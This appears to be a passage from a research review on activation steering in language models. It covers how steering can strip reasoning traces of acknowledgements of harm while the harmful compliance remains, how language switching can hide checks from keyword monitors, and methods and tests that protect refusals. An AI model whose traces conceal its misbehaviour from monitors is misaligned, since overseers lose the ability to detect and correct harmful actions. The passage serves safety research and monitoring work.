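People and automated monitors read reasoning traces to catch misbehaviour before it does damage, which works only if the traces contain signs of it. Self-jailbreaking is relatively favourable for monitoring because, in most of those traces, the model states that the request is harmful before complying. Steering against doubt could remove such statements without removing the behaviour they reveal.

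The wording of a trace may not reflect the computation behind it, as the earlier experiments with probes and word penalties showed. Under VERS, for example, a model often switched into Chinese, and an English-speaking reader or a keyword monitor would miss any checks written in Chinese. The switching made traces less readable, although this evidence comes from mathematics problems and a very strong intervention on a small model.

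The oversight concern is an inference from separate findings. None of the studies discussed here directly measured whether steering makes traces less faithful, meaning less informative about what determines the answer. They also did not test whether people or monitors detect less misbehaviour in steered traces.

Testing it would require counting warnings and harmful answers together. Suppose 100 unsteered traces end in harmful answers and 85 of them acknowledge the harm. A monitor that checks for such statements would miss 15. If steering reduces the harmful answers to 80 but only 20 of those acknowledge the harm, the monitor would miss 60. The lower compliance rate would make the model look safer, even though it had become much harder to supervise. Projecting the activations onto the perceived-harmfulness direction at the same points would help show whether steering had removed the model's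 internal representation of the harm or only the written acknowledgement.

### Protecting refusals in steered models

Reducing the steering strength lowers the risk. Steering with sparse autoencoder features made Llama-3.1-8B comply with one harmful request 1% of the time at 0.75 times the activation length and 0.2% of the time at 0.5 times. The average across all 100 requests was higher, at 4.6% for the 0.75 setting. At high strengths, compliance can also fall as the strength increases. Falcon3-7B's compliance peaked at 3% and then fell as its output became incoherent. Korznikov and colleagues count incoherent text as safe, so a low rate is reassuring only if the model still writes sensible answers.

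Steering at fewer tokens is another option. Yong and Bach restored refusals by intervening just after an excuse, which required finding the excuse first. SEAL and VERS already act only at the breaks between steps, and VERS also skips the first 256 tokens. Skipping them would protect refusals if these depended only on the opening tokens, but a reasoning model may produce its excuse or objection later. An experiment could measure how much protection each restriction gives by comparing harmful compliance when the same vector acts at every token, only at breaks, and only on mathematics problems.

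A third approach builds the protection of refusals into the vector. Aravindan, Rastogi and colleagues (2026), in *OPIUM*, start with an ordinary steering vector and adjust it to minimise

(distance from the originally steered activations on harmless prompts)² + λ (distance from the unsteered activations on harmful prompts)²

Both distances are measured at the last token in a later layer, and λ sets the weight of the second. The adjusted vector should therefore act like the original on harmless prompts and like no steering on harmful ones. The adjustment uses only 32 prompts of each kind and keeps the vector's length fixed.

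In Qwen2.5-7B, a vector for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction or shutdown) raised harmful compliance from 28.7% to 45.0%. Aravindan and colleagues report that the adjusted vector lowered harmful compliance to below the unsteered rate while keeping the intended effect. Differences of a few points may be noise, because the same unsteered model scored 32.5% on 320 requests from the same benchmark in another of their experiments. They warn that the method may fail when the wanted and unwanted effects are closely related, as they could be for a vector that suppresses doubt. They tested the method on two instruction-tuned models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. In a reasoning model, matching activations at a single token might not protect a decision that the model makes hundreds of tokens later.

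*Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) sets explicit limits instead of a fixed λ. The method improves safety as much as possible while keeping the steering effect within a set tolerance and refusals of harmless prompts at or below the unsteered level. When the vector meets a limit, the weight on that limit falls and the optimiser concentrates more on safety. According to the paper, the harm comes from a single direction within the steering vector, and removing it restores safety, even against kinds of attack not used in the optimisation, with little loss of the intended effect. Li, Fastowski and colleagues also removed a single direction but achieved much less, probably because they used a refusal direction computed from average activations instead of searching for the direction that causes the harm.

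No vector is certain to be harmless, so Xiong and colleagues recommend repeating safety tests whenever the vector, its layer or its strength changes. General ability scores are a poor substitute for these tests because steering can alter behaviours close to its target while unrelated abilities appear intact, as Goyal and Daumé (2026) note in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*. They propose checking fluency and general ability, related behaviours such as refusals, and whether those behaviours persist when the kind of prompt changes. The last check matters because plain requests can understate the damage. Before steering, Llama-2-7B-Chat complied with none of the plain requests, but an automated attack that rewrites requests already succeeded 77% of the time. Steering towards compliance raised the attack's success rate to 95%. *SteeringSafety* (2025) argues for also measuring effects on other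 safety-related behaviours, such as bias and truthfulness.

A small test can also miss an increase in harmful compliance. If steering raises a model's true harmful compliance rate from 0% to 1%, there is a 37% chance that a test with 100 independent requests will produce no harmful answers. With 400 requests, that chance falls to about 2%.
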